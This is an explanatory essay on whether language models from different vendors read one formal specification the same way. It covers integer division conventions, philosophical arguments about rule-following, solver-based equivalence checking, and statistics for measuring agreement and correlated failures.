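# Do Language Models from Different Vendors Read One Formal Specification the Same Way?

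## Formal specifications and the models that read them

A formal specification states required behaviour in a language whose grammar and meaning are both defined mathematically. Engineers write them for programming languages, communication protocols and other things that several parties must build or use in the same way. A specification in ordinary English can do the same job, but less exactly. When two people disagree about what a formal specification means, they can in principle calculate which of them is mistaken, rather than argue as they would over an English one.

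Large language models now do some of this reading. A large language model is a program that a company, its vendor, trains on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Many businesses run these models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and agents from different vendors can end up working under the same rules. That arrangement relies on the assumption that each model interprets the rules the same way. Because this assumption concerns behaviour, a model's "reading" of a specification here means the mapping from cases to verdicts or outputs that its behaviour implies when someone gives it the specification. Two models share a reading if they give the same answer in every case, even if they work differently inside.

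### Grammar and semantics

The grammar of a formal language determines which strings of symbols are well-formed. Its semantics assigns a meaning to each well-formed string. These definitions are separate, and one can change without the other.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the syntax and semantics of a toy language that has only assignment and addition. A few lines of grammar allow `x = 2+2;` and exclude `x = +;`. The grammar doesn't define what happens to x, so the language also has half a dozen rules in a style called small-step operational semantics, where each rule describes one atomic step of a computation. One rule lets the right-hand side of an assignment take a step, which here is the addition rule replacing 2+2 with 4. Once only a number remains, another rule stores it under the name x.

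If someone rewrites the addition rule so that the plus sign subtracts, the grammar stays the same, so every well-formed program is still well-formed, but x ends up as 0.

The same separation appears in specifications that working software depends on. SMT solvers are programs that determine whether a logical formula, such as one about integers, can be true. Many research groups build them, and *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2024) describes an international effort to give them common languages and interfaces. *Ints* (Tinelli, 2010), the part of the standard that covers integers, introduces the operation `div` in a single line that says it takes two integers and returns an integer. A program needs only that line to check whether a formula containing `div` is well-formed. A separate logical formula further down defines what `div` means. Without it, `div` could be any function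 that takes two integers and returns an integer, including multiplication.

### What a language model does with the text

A compiler or a solver has the definition of `div` built in as a fixed procedure. If that procedure is wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time until a programmer fixes it.

A language model receives the specification as text in its prompt, along with the task. It then predicts its answer piece by piece from the prompt and its trained parameters. No component looks up the official rule for `div` and executes it. The answer may well be right, but the rule affects it only by making some continuations more likely than others. In the experiments of Thimmaiah and colleagues, tools that execute the formal rules compute the correct results, while the models receive the rules and a program in a prompt and have to predict the result.

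The other influence on the answer is the model's prior, which is what the model assumes from training when the specification is absent or ignored. A model that answers from its prior gives 4 for 2+2 under either version of the toy language. That answer is correct under the ordinary version, so it doesn't show whether the rules had any effect. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) point out in *Measuring What a Specification Determines* that models sharing a specification can ignore one of its rules and still agree because they have the same industry default.

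An agent that can run code avoids only part of the difficulty by handing the work to a real compiler or solver. The tool faithfully executes its input, but the model still wrote that input and often chose the programming language too.

### Degrees of formality

Few of the specifications people give to language models are fully formal. Four degrees of formality matter for the evidence, and a rule for dividing an account's balance among n parties can illustrate each.

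A complete formal semantics is at the strict end, and gives every expression of a language a mathematical meaning. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote two such semantics for a cut-down version of the programming language C. If the dividing rule is written in a language with a complete semantics, anyone with the right tool can compute what each party gets.

A machine-checked contract covers less. It attaches conditions to part of a program, for example that n times the share plus the remainder must equal the balance, and a tool checks that the program meets them. The conditions are exact, but more than one program may satisfy them.

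Structured technical rules are mostly not formal, although they look it. The specification that Grynets and colleagues studied governs moving a database from one system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL. It has 18 documents totalling 61,709 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and consists largely of exact commands and decision tables. One entry converts an Oracle whole-number column of up to nine digits to PostgreSQL's `integer` type, and a column of up to 18 digits to `bigint`. Software can check that no dependencies are circular, that each rule is stated in one place, that no document contradicts the system-wide constraints, and that every decision is either settled or listed as an open question. These checks cover how the specification is organised, but the meaning of each rule still depends on technical English. At this degree of formality, the dividing rule might be a table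 row that reads "negative balance: round down".

The least formal specification is a behavioural document in prose, such as one a vendor might write to describe how its models should act. In such a document, the rule might be "split the balance fairly and do not let rounding favour anyone". No tool can settle a dispute over that sentence, so a person or another model has to.

### Why a shared reading matters

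The clearest reason to compare how models read a specification is trade. If two firms let their agents settle accounts under shared rules, each agent acts on its own reading of them. Where the readings differ, one agent pays what it computes to be the full amount and the other records a shortfall, which looks like cheating even though neither agent cheated.

A cooperating agent may keep an agreement only if its partner does too, in which case it must also be able to recognise compliance. A partner that complies under a different reading of the specification will appear to have broken the rules, and the agent may retaliate or withdraw.

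An operator may also have one vendor's model review the work of another's, hoping that models with different training make different mistakes. This only works if both models apply the same standard. A reviewer that reads the specification differently will reject some correct work and pass some faulty work. The operator therefore wants models that make different errors but read the specification the same way, and it is hard to get both because training shapes both.

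### Two agents divide a balance

Suppose two agents from different vendors keep the accounts of a joint venture and settle them by one line of specification:

`share = balance div n`

The balance is a whole number of cents, n is the number of parties, and `div` is integer division, which returns a whole number even when the division does not come out even. Leijen (2001), in *Division and Modulus for Computer Scientists*, lists the conditions that any sensible version should meet. The quotient q is an integer. The balance D, the divisor d and the remainder r satisfy D = d·q + r. The remainder is smaller in size than the divisor. As Leijen notes, these conditions do not single out one pair of q and r, and whoever defines the operation has to choose. There are three common choices:

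- Truncating division drops the fraction, which rounds the quotient toward zero.
- Flooring division rounds the quotient down, toward negative infinity.
- Euclidean division picks the quotient that leaves a remainder of zero or more.

For 7 and 2, with every combination of signs, they give:

| Division | Exact value | Truncating | Flooring | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 div 2 | 3.5 | 3, remainder 1 | 3, remainder 1 | 3, remainder 1 |
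| −7 div 2 | −3.5 | −3, remainder −1 | −4, remainder 1 | −4, remainder 1 |
| 7 div −2 | −3.5 | −3, remainder 1 | −4, remainder −1 | −3, remainder 1 |
| −7 div −2 | 3.5 | 3, remainder −1 | 3, remainder −1 | 4, remainder 1 |

If one agent truncates and the other floors, the venture's owners could test both on a thousand positive balances before it starts and find complete agreement. If the account then went overdrawn by seven cents, the truncating agent would compute that each of the two parties owes three cents, with one cent still outstanding. The flooring agent would compute that each owes four, with one cent left over. Both ledgers would add up, since 2·(−3) − 1 and 2·(−4) + 1 are both −7, so an auditor who looked at only one would find no error.

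The balance of −7 is a separating case, meaning an input on which two readings give different results. The thousand positive balances contained no separating cases, and adding more positive balances would not have produced one. Boute observed in *The Euclidean Definition of the Functions div and mod* (1992) that all definitions agree when both numbers are positive, so any reason to prefer one must come from the cases where they differ. A test meant to tell the definitions apart must also use those cases.

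Testing with negative balances may not reveal the difference between the definitions either. When the division comes out even, all three return the exact quotient, so −8 div 2 is −4 under each. With two parties, truncating and flooring differ only for odd negative balances, so a tester could try round numbers such as −10, −200 and −5,000 and see no difference.

Flooring and Euclidean division are even harder to tell apart, because they differ only when the divisor is negative. Here the divisor n is the number of people in a venture, so an agent that floors and an agent that uses the Euclidean definition will always agree on a share. If someone reuses the line in a setting where n can be negative, the two readings can produce different results.

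### Which definition the languages use

All three are used in practice. Truncation is standard in C and its relatives. IBM's *Division operator /*, a documentation page for C and C++, states that the result rounds toward zero if either operand is negative. Microsoft's *Division Operator /*, an archived section of the Java language specification, gives the same rule for Java. For Rust, the user who started the forum thread *Is i32 / always round towards 0?* ran the four divisions in the table and got 3, −3, −3 and 3, which also matches truncation.

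In the language reference, Python's *Expressions* defines the operator `//` as mathematical division with the floor function applied to the result. Leijen lists Haskell and Oberon as also using floored division. Tinelli's file for SMT solvers uses the Euclidean definition, and so does the proof assistant Lean, partly for compatibility with SMT-LIB, according to a source comment that LeanSearch reproduces.

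The spelling of the operator is no guide either. `div` truncates in Pascal, and also in the simulation language of 20-sim's *Integer Division*. In Haskell `div` floors. In SMT-LIB it is Euclidean. A model that has trained on public code and manuals has very probably met all of these, and nothing in `share = balance div n` shows which language the line belongs to. Harrison

 and Tinelli discussed the choice on the SMT-LIB mailing list before the standard had any definition of `div`. In that exchange Harrison (2008), in *Integer division*, reported that most programming languages and hardware truncate while most interactive theorem provers floor. So a model that treats the line as program code might lean one way and a model that treats it as mathematics the other. Which way any particular model leans is something to measure.

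Running code does not settle the matter. An agent that checks its arithmetic in Python gets −4 for the overdrawn account, while an agent that writes the same check in Rust gets −3, and each result is correct under that language's rules.

Prose about a language can also conflict with its definition. A report on Python's issue tracker, *Python tutorial misleads users about floor division behavior*, objects to the official tutorial's description of `//` as "discarding any fractional result". That phrase describes truncation, which matches Python's behavior only when the quotient is not negative. The person who filed it had noticed several presenters, some of them usually careful, getting the negative case wrong.

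Which of the two agents is right depends on what else their specification contains. If it adopts the SMT-LIB definition, the share is −4 and the agent that truncated has misread the specification. If it contains only Leijen's basic conditions, both agents comply, and the problem is the specification's low determinacy, where determinacy is the proportion of relevant decisions that all conforming implementations must resolve in the same way. If it contains only the line itself, with no semantics for `div`, each agent's answer comes entirely from its prior.

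Tests alone cannot distinguish these situations. In *What kind of integer division does D use?*, m.helvensteijn (2009), a user of the programming language D, complained that the language's description was ambiguous for negative operands, then ran a test and found that the compiler truncated. The test showed what one compiler did but did not resolve the ambiguity in the description. The older ANSI standard for C had a similar gap. Leijen explains that most compilers truncated anyway because they used the processor's division instruction. Comparing those compilers on negative numbers would have shown agreement on a point that the standard left open.

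## What it would mean for two models to read a specification identically

The C compilers that all truncated negative quotients gave the same results, although the old standard did not require truncation. Whether they read the standard identically depends on what has to match: only the results on cases that somebody tried, the results on every possible case, the steps that lead to those results, or the internal states that produce the steps.

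### Four standards of sameness

To see how these differ, suppose the first ten parcels in a delivery are free and each further parcel costs 2. Model A computes the fee for x parcels as `if x > 10 then 2·(x − 10) else 0`. Model B doubles x, subtracts 20 and replaces any negative result with zero. Model C starts charging one parcel too early, with `if x ≥ 10 then 2·(x − 9) else 0`.

The weakest standard is tested agreement, meaning the same results on the cases someone tried. All three models return 0 on deliveries of 3, 5 and 8 parcels, but strictly this shows only that they agree on those three inputs. If a tester draws 1,000 independent random cases from the work the models will later do and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement on that work is probably below 0.3 percent. The models could still disagree on rare cases, and the test gives no protection against a counterparty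 who picks the inputs.

Two models fully agree, and so share a reading, when they give the same results on every possible case. An operator can then replace one with the other, and both will record the same shortfalls. Models A and B meet this standard, but model C does not. A and B could still share a wrong reading.

A and B nevertheless work differently, because A compares x with ten and B never does. They would fail a standard that requires two models to apply the same rules in the same steps. If two models do take the same steps, an auditor can compare their working line by line and expect an amendment to one rule to affect both in the same way.

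The strictest sense is having the same internal representation, in which matching internal states stand for the same parts of the rule and drive the same steps. A researcher who found the state that stands for the ten free parcels in one model could then find and alter its counterpart in the other. Models from different vendors differ in size and design, so their internal states cannot be literally the same, and the researcher has to choose a mapping between them. A loose enough mapping would match almost any two systems that give the same outputs.

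A stricter standard for identical reading isn't always better. Two agents that trade need to agree on every case that can arise between them, but they don't need to reach their answers the same way. An operator who has one model review another's work may even prefer that the two take different steps.

### Three causes of divergence

Suppose two models charge different fees for a delivery of 57 parcels. The specification may be ambiguous, for example because it doesn't define whether an empty return box counts as a parcel. One model may have misread a clear rule, as model C did. Or a model may have read the rule correctly but made a mistake in applying it, such as dropping the carried 1 when doubling 47 and returning 84 instead of 94.

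Each cause needs a different fix. An open point needs a new rule from the specification's author, a misreading may need clearer wording or another model, and a slip needs a calculator. The causes are easy to confuse. Grynets and colleagues admitted models to their panel only after a fixed qualifying test, because their method would have scored disagreement caused by a weak model's errors as ambiguity in the specification.

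Running the same case several times helps distinguish slips from misreadings, because random slips change from run to run and a misreading usually does not. But some slips are systematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who answers 28 to 19 + 19 and makes the same kind of mistake in other sums. Her answers fit both the explanation that she means addition and always forgets to carry, and the explanation that she is correctly computing a different function that has no carrying.

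For a language model, this means that we cannot tell a systematic slip from a misreading by results alone and have to look at the steps. The philosopher Saul Kripke relied on the same kind of evidence in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: a person can count as adding despite wrong answers if those answers "seem to agree with ours in procedure". Smith's answer of 28 meets this condition because column addition gives 28 when the carry is left out, but an answer of 5 to 68 + 57 does not.

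### What a specification determines

Open points have an exact definition. In the notation of Grynets and colleagues, a specification S comes with a set Δ of decisions, and an implementation M gives each decision δ a resolution M(δ). M conforms to S, written M ⊨ S, when its resolutions satisfy all the rules. S determines δ when every pair of conforming implementations resolves it identically:

S ⊢ δ if and only if M(δ) = M′(δ) for all M, M′ ⊨ S

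Det(S) is the set of decisions that S determines, and determinacy is its share of all decisions:

det(S) = |Det(S)| / |Δ|

The following invented specification has ten decisions, most of them borrowed from the Oracle-to-PostgreSQL migration that Grynets and colleagues studied.

| Decision | What the rules require | Determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Target version | PostgreSQL 16 | Yes |
| Text encoding | UTF8 | Yes |
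| Style of names | Lowercase, unquoted | Yes |
| Whole-number column of nine digits | `integer` | Yes |
| Oracle `DATE` column | `timestamp(0)` | Yes |
| Bitmap index | GIN index | Yes |
| Column that refers to a nine-digit key | No rule of its own, but such columns take the type of the key | Yes |
| Generated keys | A sequence or an identity column | No |
| Timing of the move | Listed as an open question | No |
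| Empty strings | No rule | No |

Here det(S) is 7/10. The column that refers to a key counts as determined even though no rule mentions it, because two other rules together allow only `integer`. The generated keys have a rule, but it permits two answers, so that decision is undetermined.

The definition covers all conforming implementations, including ones that nobody has written. Two conforming implementations that differ on a decision are therefore enough to prove that the specification leaves it open, but no number of matching implementations can prove that the specification determines it. Suppose two models conform, both choose identity columns and a single overnight move out of habit, and differ only on empty strings. They agree on nine decisions out of ten, although the specification determines only seven. If both also convert Oracle's `DATE` to PostgreSQL's `date`, which drops the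 time of day, they still agree on nine, but neither conforms. Mistakes that the models don't share would lower agreement, possibly below seven. Agreement is a poor stand-in for determinacy in principle, and an attempt to estimate determinacy from agreement also failed in practice.

If the rules contradict each other, no implementation can conform, so no two conforming implementations can differ and det(S) equals 1. A high score therefore means little until someone shows that at least one implementation can conform. The score also depends on how the author counts decisions. Listing the nine-digit rule separately for fifty columns would raise the example's score from 7 out of 10 to 56 out of 59 without making the specification any clearer.

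### Plus and quus

A finite test alone cannot establish full agreement when the number of possible cases is unlimited. Whatever inputs are tested, two functions can give the same results on all of them and still differ on an untested input.

Kripke's argument, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, goes further. Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant another function, quus:

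x quus y = x + y if both x and y are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every past answer fits quus as well as it fits addition, so someone who wants to go on as before should perhaps answer 5. The argument depends on a step that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. Kripke had given himself only a finite number of examples, so "who is to say what function this was?"

The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, and still denies that anything singles out addition. Citing a more basic rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't help. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can reply that the person always meant "quount" by "count", and the same question arises about "count".

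Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models, with training data replacing the person's past sums. In their addition experiment, models were almost always right on lengths covered by their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range, some considerably, but did not remove the collapse. Barman and colleagues reason that a model that had learned the rule should get worse only gradually, if at all. The experiment is good evidence that success on short sums doesn't carry over to long ones, but weaker evidence about what the models had learned instead, since a system that loses its place in long columns may not be computing any other definite function.

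Kripke's argument includes the modest claim that finite tests do not reveal which function someone is computing. This alone means that two models' agreement on tests does not establish that they agree on every input. The argument also includes the radical claim that there is no fact about which function someone is computing. Most philosophical replies address the radical claim, and they work better for some purposes than for others.

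### Dispositions, simplicity and shared practice

According to one reply, a person means addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum, including in cases that never come up. This account suits language models unusually well, because a model with fixed parameters and no randomness has a definite output for every prompt it can accept, including untested ones. Anyone with access to the model can run an untested case to find out how the model treats it.

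Kripke objected that human dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to grasp before dying. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it could never get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same glass, while a person who could add any two numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. A language model is similarly limited by its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. This limit matters to a philosopher asking whether the model means addition, but it doesn't affect two agents settling invoices, because they will never encounter a number that long.

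Smith's missing carry is a harder problem for the dispositional reply. If she means whatever she is disposed to answer, she can never be wrong. But comparing two models does not require a notion of error, because full agreement concerns only what each would output. Deciding which model misread the specification does require one, and if the specification is fully formal, its semantics determines the answer.

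Another reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis argued in 1983 that quaddition is a less eligible meaning than addition because its definition needs an extra clause. More recently, James Shaw has defended a version in which addition is the most regular and uniform way to continue. Boghossian doubts that naturalness, which Lewis designed for properties and laws of nature, extends to mathematical functions.

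Preferring the simplest reading also has a practical problem for specifications, because real rules often look like quus. The migration's column types, tax bands, fee caps and the ten free parcels all change at a threshold. A reader who always preferred the most uniform continuation would get these wrong, and two models with the same bias toward simplicity could agree perfectly while missing the same exception.

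Kripke answered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that people are entitled to say Jones means addition when his answers match the community's often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. Customers can then tell a grocer who counts as they do from one who does not. Baker and Hacker contest this interpretation of Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard the sceptical argument as an absurdity that he would never have accepted, and they also reject the appeal to a community.

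Barman and colleagues point out that the reply fits models less well than speakers. Ongoing correction holds a speaker to a rule, but a model under test is scored against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. The reply also requires deciding who belongs to the community. If the community includes other language models, an error they all share counts as the correct answer. For a formal specification, it makes more sense to count the people who maintain the language and its tools, since they can correct a model that departs from the published definition.

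### Translation and the regress of rules

W. V. O. Quine reached a related conclusion by imagining a translator among people whose language is entirely unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and checks the guess by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions. A second translator writes "undetached rabbit-part". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the same evidence supports both translations, because a rabbit-part is present whenever a rabbit is. Quine claimed that no fact makes either translation right, not just that the right one is hard to discover.

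He thought this held within a single language too. In a passage reproduced in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he imagines translating English into the unknown language with one manual and back into English with a rival one. The resulting English sentences might not fit where the originals stood, even though both manuals are consistent with all of the speakers' behavior.

A rule might stop all payments if a ledger contains a disputed record. One model might take "record" to mean a whole record and another to mean a line of a record. If a record is disputed exactly when one of its lines is, both models will stop payments in the same cases. Another rule limiting the ledger to 100 records would normally expose the difference, because lines outnumber records. But the difference would stay hidden if the second model also took "number of records" to mean the number of groups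 that the lines form. Quine's argument depends on the possibility of such compensating adjustments.

If the adjustments succeed everywhere, the two models agree in every case, so Quine's indeterminacy does not prevent trade between them. It does affect claims about what the models represent when they agree. Its extent is disputed, and *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high. The practical danger is adjustments that work only for the current rules, because the models' agreement may then disappear when somebody adds a rule about counting.

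Adding instructions on how to apply the rules cannot fully prevent such trouble, as Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows. Achilles has two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A) and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He wants the Tortoise to accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that they lead to Z, so Achilles adds a premise C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but still not Z. Achilles adds D, which says that Z follows from A, B and C, then E, and months later he is still adding premises.

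Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual moral, that a logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. Those rules have to operate on the premises, because any rule Achilles writes down becomes another premise. A proof checker avoids the regress because its program performs the inference. A sentence in a prompt such as "apply every rule whose condition holds" has no such program behind it and is just more text for the model to process. Grynets and colleagues gave models about 1,900 extra tokens of similar guidance on how to use their specification, and compliance did not measurably change. Their measurements were noisy and covered one specification, so other guidance might do better. Carroll's argument allows for guidance that works, but it implies that success depends on what the model already does with instructions.

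### Non-standard numbers

Even the usual axioms of arithmetic, known as first-order Peano arithmetic, permit more than one interpretation. The axioms cover zero, the successor of a number, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. "First-order" means that statements can generalise over numbers but not over sets of numbers. Logicians call any structure that satisfies the axioms a model of them, a usage unrelated to language models. The standard model is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

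We can find another by adding a new symbol c to the language, along with the infinite list of axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy Peano's axioms and any finite selection from this list, if c stands for a large enough number. The compactness theorem of first-order logic states that if every finite part of a set of axioms has a model, the whole set has one. So some structure satisfies all of Peano's axioms and also contains an element greater than every ordinary number. Adding more first-order axioms doesn't rule out such structures, because the same construction works even if we start with every first-order statement that is true of the ordinary numbers.

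The effect on a specification depends on the kind of statement. The axioms prove every correct sum of particular numbers, so 68 + 57 is 125 in all of these structures, and the differences between them don't affect how two agents calculate invoices. The differences can affect unbounded statements. "Every request eventually gets a reply" means that for each request there is a number n such that the reply comes after n steps. In a non-standard structure, n might be one of the extra elements, and the sentence would hold although no reply ever came after an ordinary number of steps.

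Second-order arithmetic, which can generalise over sets of numbers, does fix the structure of the numbers. But no mechanical procedure can generate all of its consequences, and a follower of Kripke can still ask what fixes the meaning of "all sets".

### Proving that two readings agree

A solver can compare two readings on all cases at once, rather than on a finite set of tests, if both can be written as formulas in a decidable logic. In such a logic, an algorithm can settle every question in finite time. The operator gives the solver the two formulas, f and g, and asks for an input x with f(x) ≠ g(x). If no such input exists, the readings fully agree. Otherwise, the solver returns such an input as a separating case.

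The parcel fees are simple enough for a solver to compare. Under both models A and B, the fee is zero up to ten parcels, and above ten their formulas, 2·(x − 10) and 2x − 20, are equal. The solver would therefore report that A and B agree for every number of parcels. For A and C, it would return a number, ten or greater, at which the fees differ. At ten parcels, for example, the fee is 0 under A and 2 under C, which the tests on 3, 5 and 8 parcels could not have shown.

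These formulas use only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. The theory of the integers under those operations is decidable and complete, so each of its sentences is either true in all structures that satisfy its axioms or false in all of them. Non-standard elements therefore cannot change the solver's answer. Once a rule multiplies two unknown quantities, no algorithm can settle every question, and the solver may return no answer or run forever. Limiting the numbers to a fixed size, as computers usually do, makes the problem decidable again, though solving it can be very slow. If a rule requires "reasonable notice", someone must decide how many days that is before the solver can check the rule.

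A proof that two formulas are equivalent also does not show that either is correct, since both models may have misread the specification in the same way. If the specification is itself a formula in the same logic, the operator can compare each model's formula with it directly.

The solver cannot check whether a model acts on the formula it wrote. A model may write `x > 10` when asked for its reading and then charge for the tenth parcel when it handles a delivery. Barman and colleagues test the ability to state a rule separately from the ability to apply it. They paired each of 214 mathematical word problems with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. The models had to produce the general function behind a problem and also apply it to the numbers in the variant. An operator could do the same with a specification, but checking a model's decisions against its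 formula means trying cases one by one, which is again subject to the limits of finite testing.

Alternatively, the agent can run its formula as code on every delivery. The formula then determines the fee, and a solver's proof about two formulas holds for the fees two agents compute from the same input. Each agent still has to decide what input to give its formula. If a crate contains three boxes, one agent may enter one parcel and the other may enter three, so identical formulas can produce different fees.

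## How agreement between readings is measured

A solver can compare two readings only after someone has written both as formulas. Without formulas, the evidence is a record of each model's answers on a set of cases. The simplest summary of that record is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which the two models give the same answer. It can be high even when neither model's answers depend on the cases.

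### Correcting for chance

Suppose two models judge whether each of 100 payments complies with a specification. Each model allows 90 payments and forbids 10, and the two models agree on 84.

| | B allows | B forbids |
|---|---|---|
| A allows | 82 | 8 |
| A forbids | 8 | 2 |

Two machines that ignored the payments and allowed 90 percent of them at random would be expected to agree on 82. Both would allow 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and both would forbid 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

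κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two models, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11. Complete agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number. The score is so low because both models forbade only two of the 18 payments that at least one of them forbade, as the table shows.

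Kappa also depends heavily on the mix of cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz et al., 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who decided from the eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed. On the left eyes they agreed in 53 cases, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to split the 53 agreed cases almost evenly between yes and no, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. A kappa from a test set of mostly lawful payments therefore can't be compared with one from a balanced set.

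Reporting agreement separately for each verdict avoids some of this confusion. If both models allow a payments, both forbid d, and they disagree on b + c, agreement on allowing is 2a/(2a + b + c) and agreement on forbidding is 2d/(2d + b + c). For the 100 payments, these are 91 percent and 20 percent. The 20 percent should concern an operator who wants the specification to stop bad payments.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* raises a serious objection to how kappa defines chance agreement. Two raters may put most cases in one class because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there, and kappa does not account for that expertise. If 90 percent of the payments are lawful, a low kappa may mostly mean that the test contained too few unlawful ones to reveal much. Adding unlawful payments would help more than choosing another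 statistic. When both models allow every payment, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several judges. For each case, the tester computes the share of pairs of judges who agree, then averages these shares to get P̄. If p_j is the share of all verdicts that fall in category j, the formula is:

κ = (P̄ − P̄_e) / (1 − P̄_e), where P̄_e = Σ p_j²

Suppose three models judge ten payments. They unanimously allow six, unanimously forbid one, and split two to one in favour of allowing the other three. In a split case, only one of the three pairs of models agrees, so P̄ is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.8. Of the 30 verdicts, 24 are "allow", so P̄_e is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

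The result is 0.38 whether each model dissents once or one model dissents all three times. In the second case the other two models agree on every payment, which an operator choosing between vendors would want to know, so a tester should publish the pairwise figures too. When judges have more than two verdicts to choose from, it also helps to look at each category separately, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises, because the overall score can hide a category with high agreement and low kappa.

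### Agreement between failures

A tester can compute percentage agreement and kappa without knowing the right answers. If a reference implementation supplies those answers, the tester can also check whether two models fail on the same cases, which matters when one model reviews another's work.

The phi coefficient measures this overlap. Let N11 be the number of cases on which both models fail, N00 the number on which neither does, and N10 and N01 the numbers on which only one does. The formula, which *CREBench* (2026) applies to tasks in reverse engineering, is:

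φ = (N11·N00 − N10·N01) / √[(N11 + N10)(N01 + N00)(N11 + N01)(N10 + N00)]

Phi is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same cases and about 0 if their failures are unrelated. If each model fails on 10 of 1,000 cases, and both fail on five of the same ones, phi is 0.49.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, instead compare the number of shared failures with the number expected if failures were independent. With F_i and F_j failures in T tests, the expected number is F_i·F_j/T, here 0.1. They divide the difference between the two by its standard deviation to get a score, Z, which here is about 15.6. Z equals φ·√(T − 1), so it rises with the number of tests even if the degree of overlap stays the same. Z is therefore useful for deciding whether chance could explain the overlap, and φ for judging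 how strong the overlap is.

Phi is undefined if either model never fails, which is a common problem with good programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents had written from one English specification. On a million inputs, 27 of the programs never failed, so phi was defined for only 210 of the 1,128 possible pairs.

Phi can also be low when one model shares all of the other's failures. If one model fails 10 of 1,000 cases and a second fails those same 10 plus 90 more, phi is only 0.30, although the second model would catch none of the first model's errors. Phi does not distinguish between different wrong answers either. Ron and colleagues count a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differs from the reference, so two programs that fail on the same case may have produced quite different outputs.

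*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. On one set of four-option questions, the average was about 60 percent, compared with the one third expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Those questions tested general knowledge rather than the reading of a specification, but the measure is easy to apply to specifications too. If a specification defines `div` as Euclidean division and both models evaluate `−7 div 2` as −3, they have probably both substituted truncating division.

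The measure is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. It can also mislead when models are more likely to choose one wrong answer than the others, because a baseline of one third is then too low. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) address this by using all the models outside the pair to estimate how often wrong answers match on each question. But if every vendor's model misreads a rule in a specification the same way, that misreading becomes part of the baseline, and the correction removes the agreement that should worry the operator.

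### What a sample of cases can prove

Suppose two models agree on all of n randomly drawn cases. If their true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, setting this probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95 percent bound on the rate of disagreement. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can claim, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below 1 percent.

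In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, each program had to pass 200 random cases before the main test. Passing all 200 only bounds the failure rate at 1.5 percent, and the worst program that passed went on to fail 10,469 of the million main cases, or about 1 percent. A program with that failure rate has about a 12 percent chance of passing all 200 cases.

A tester can also use this calculation to choose how many cases to run. If 2 percent of live cases separate two readings, the chance of missing all of them in n random cases is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 149. If only one live case in 10,000 separates the readings, the tester needs about 30,000 random cases to get below the same 5 percent threshold.

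These figures hold only if the test cases come from the same distribution as the live work. Suppose 2 percent of live cases separate the readings, but only 0.1 percent of the cases in the tester's collection do. Then 149 draws from the collection have about a 14 percent chance of including at least one case that separates them. If the collection contains no such cases, as with the joint venture's positive balances, no number of draws will find one. The bound 3/n would still shrink with every extra case, but it would apply only to positive balances.

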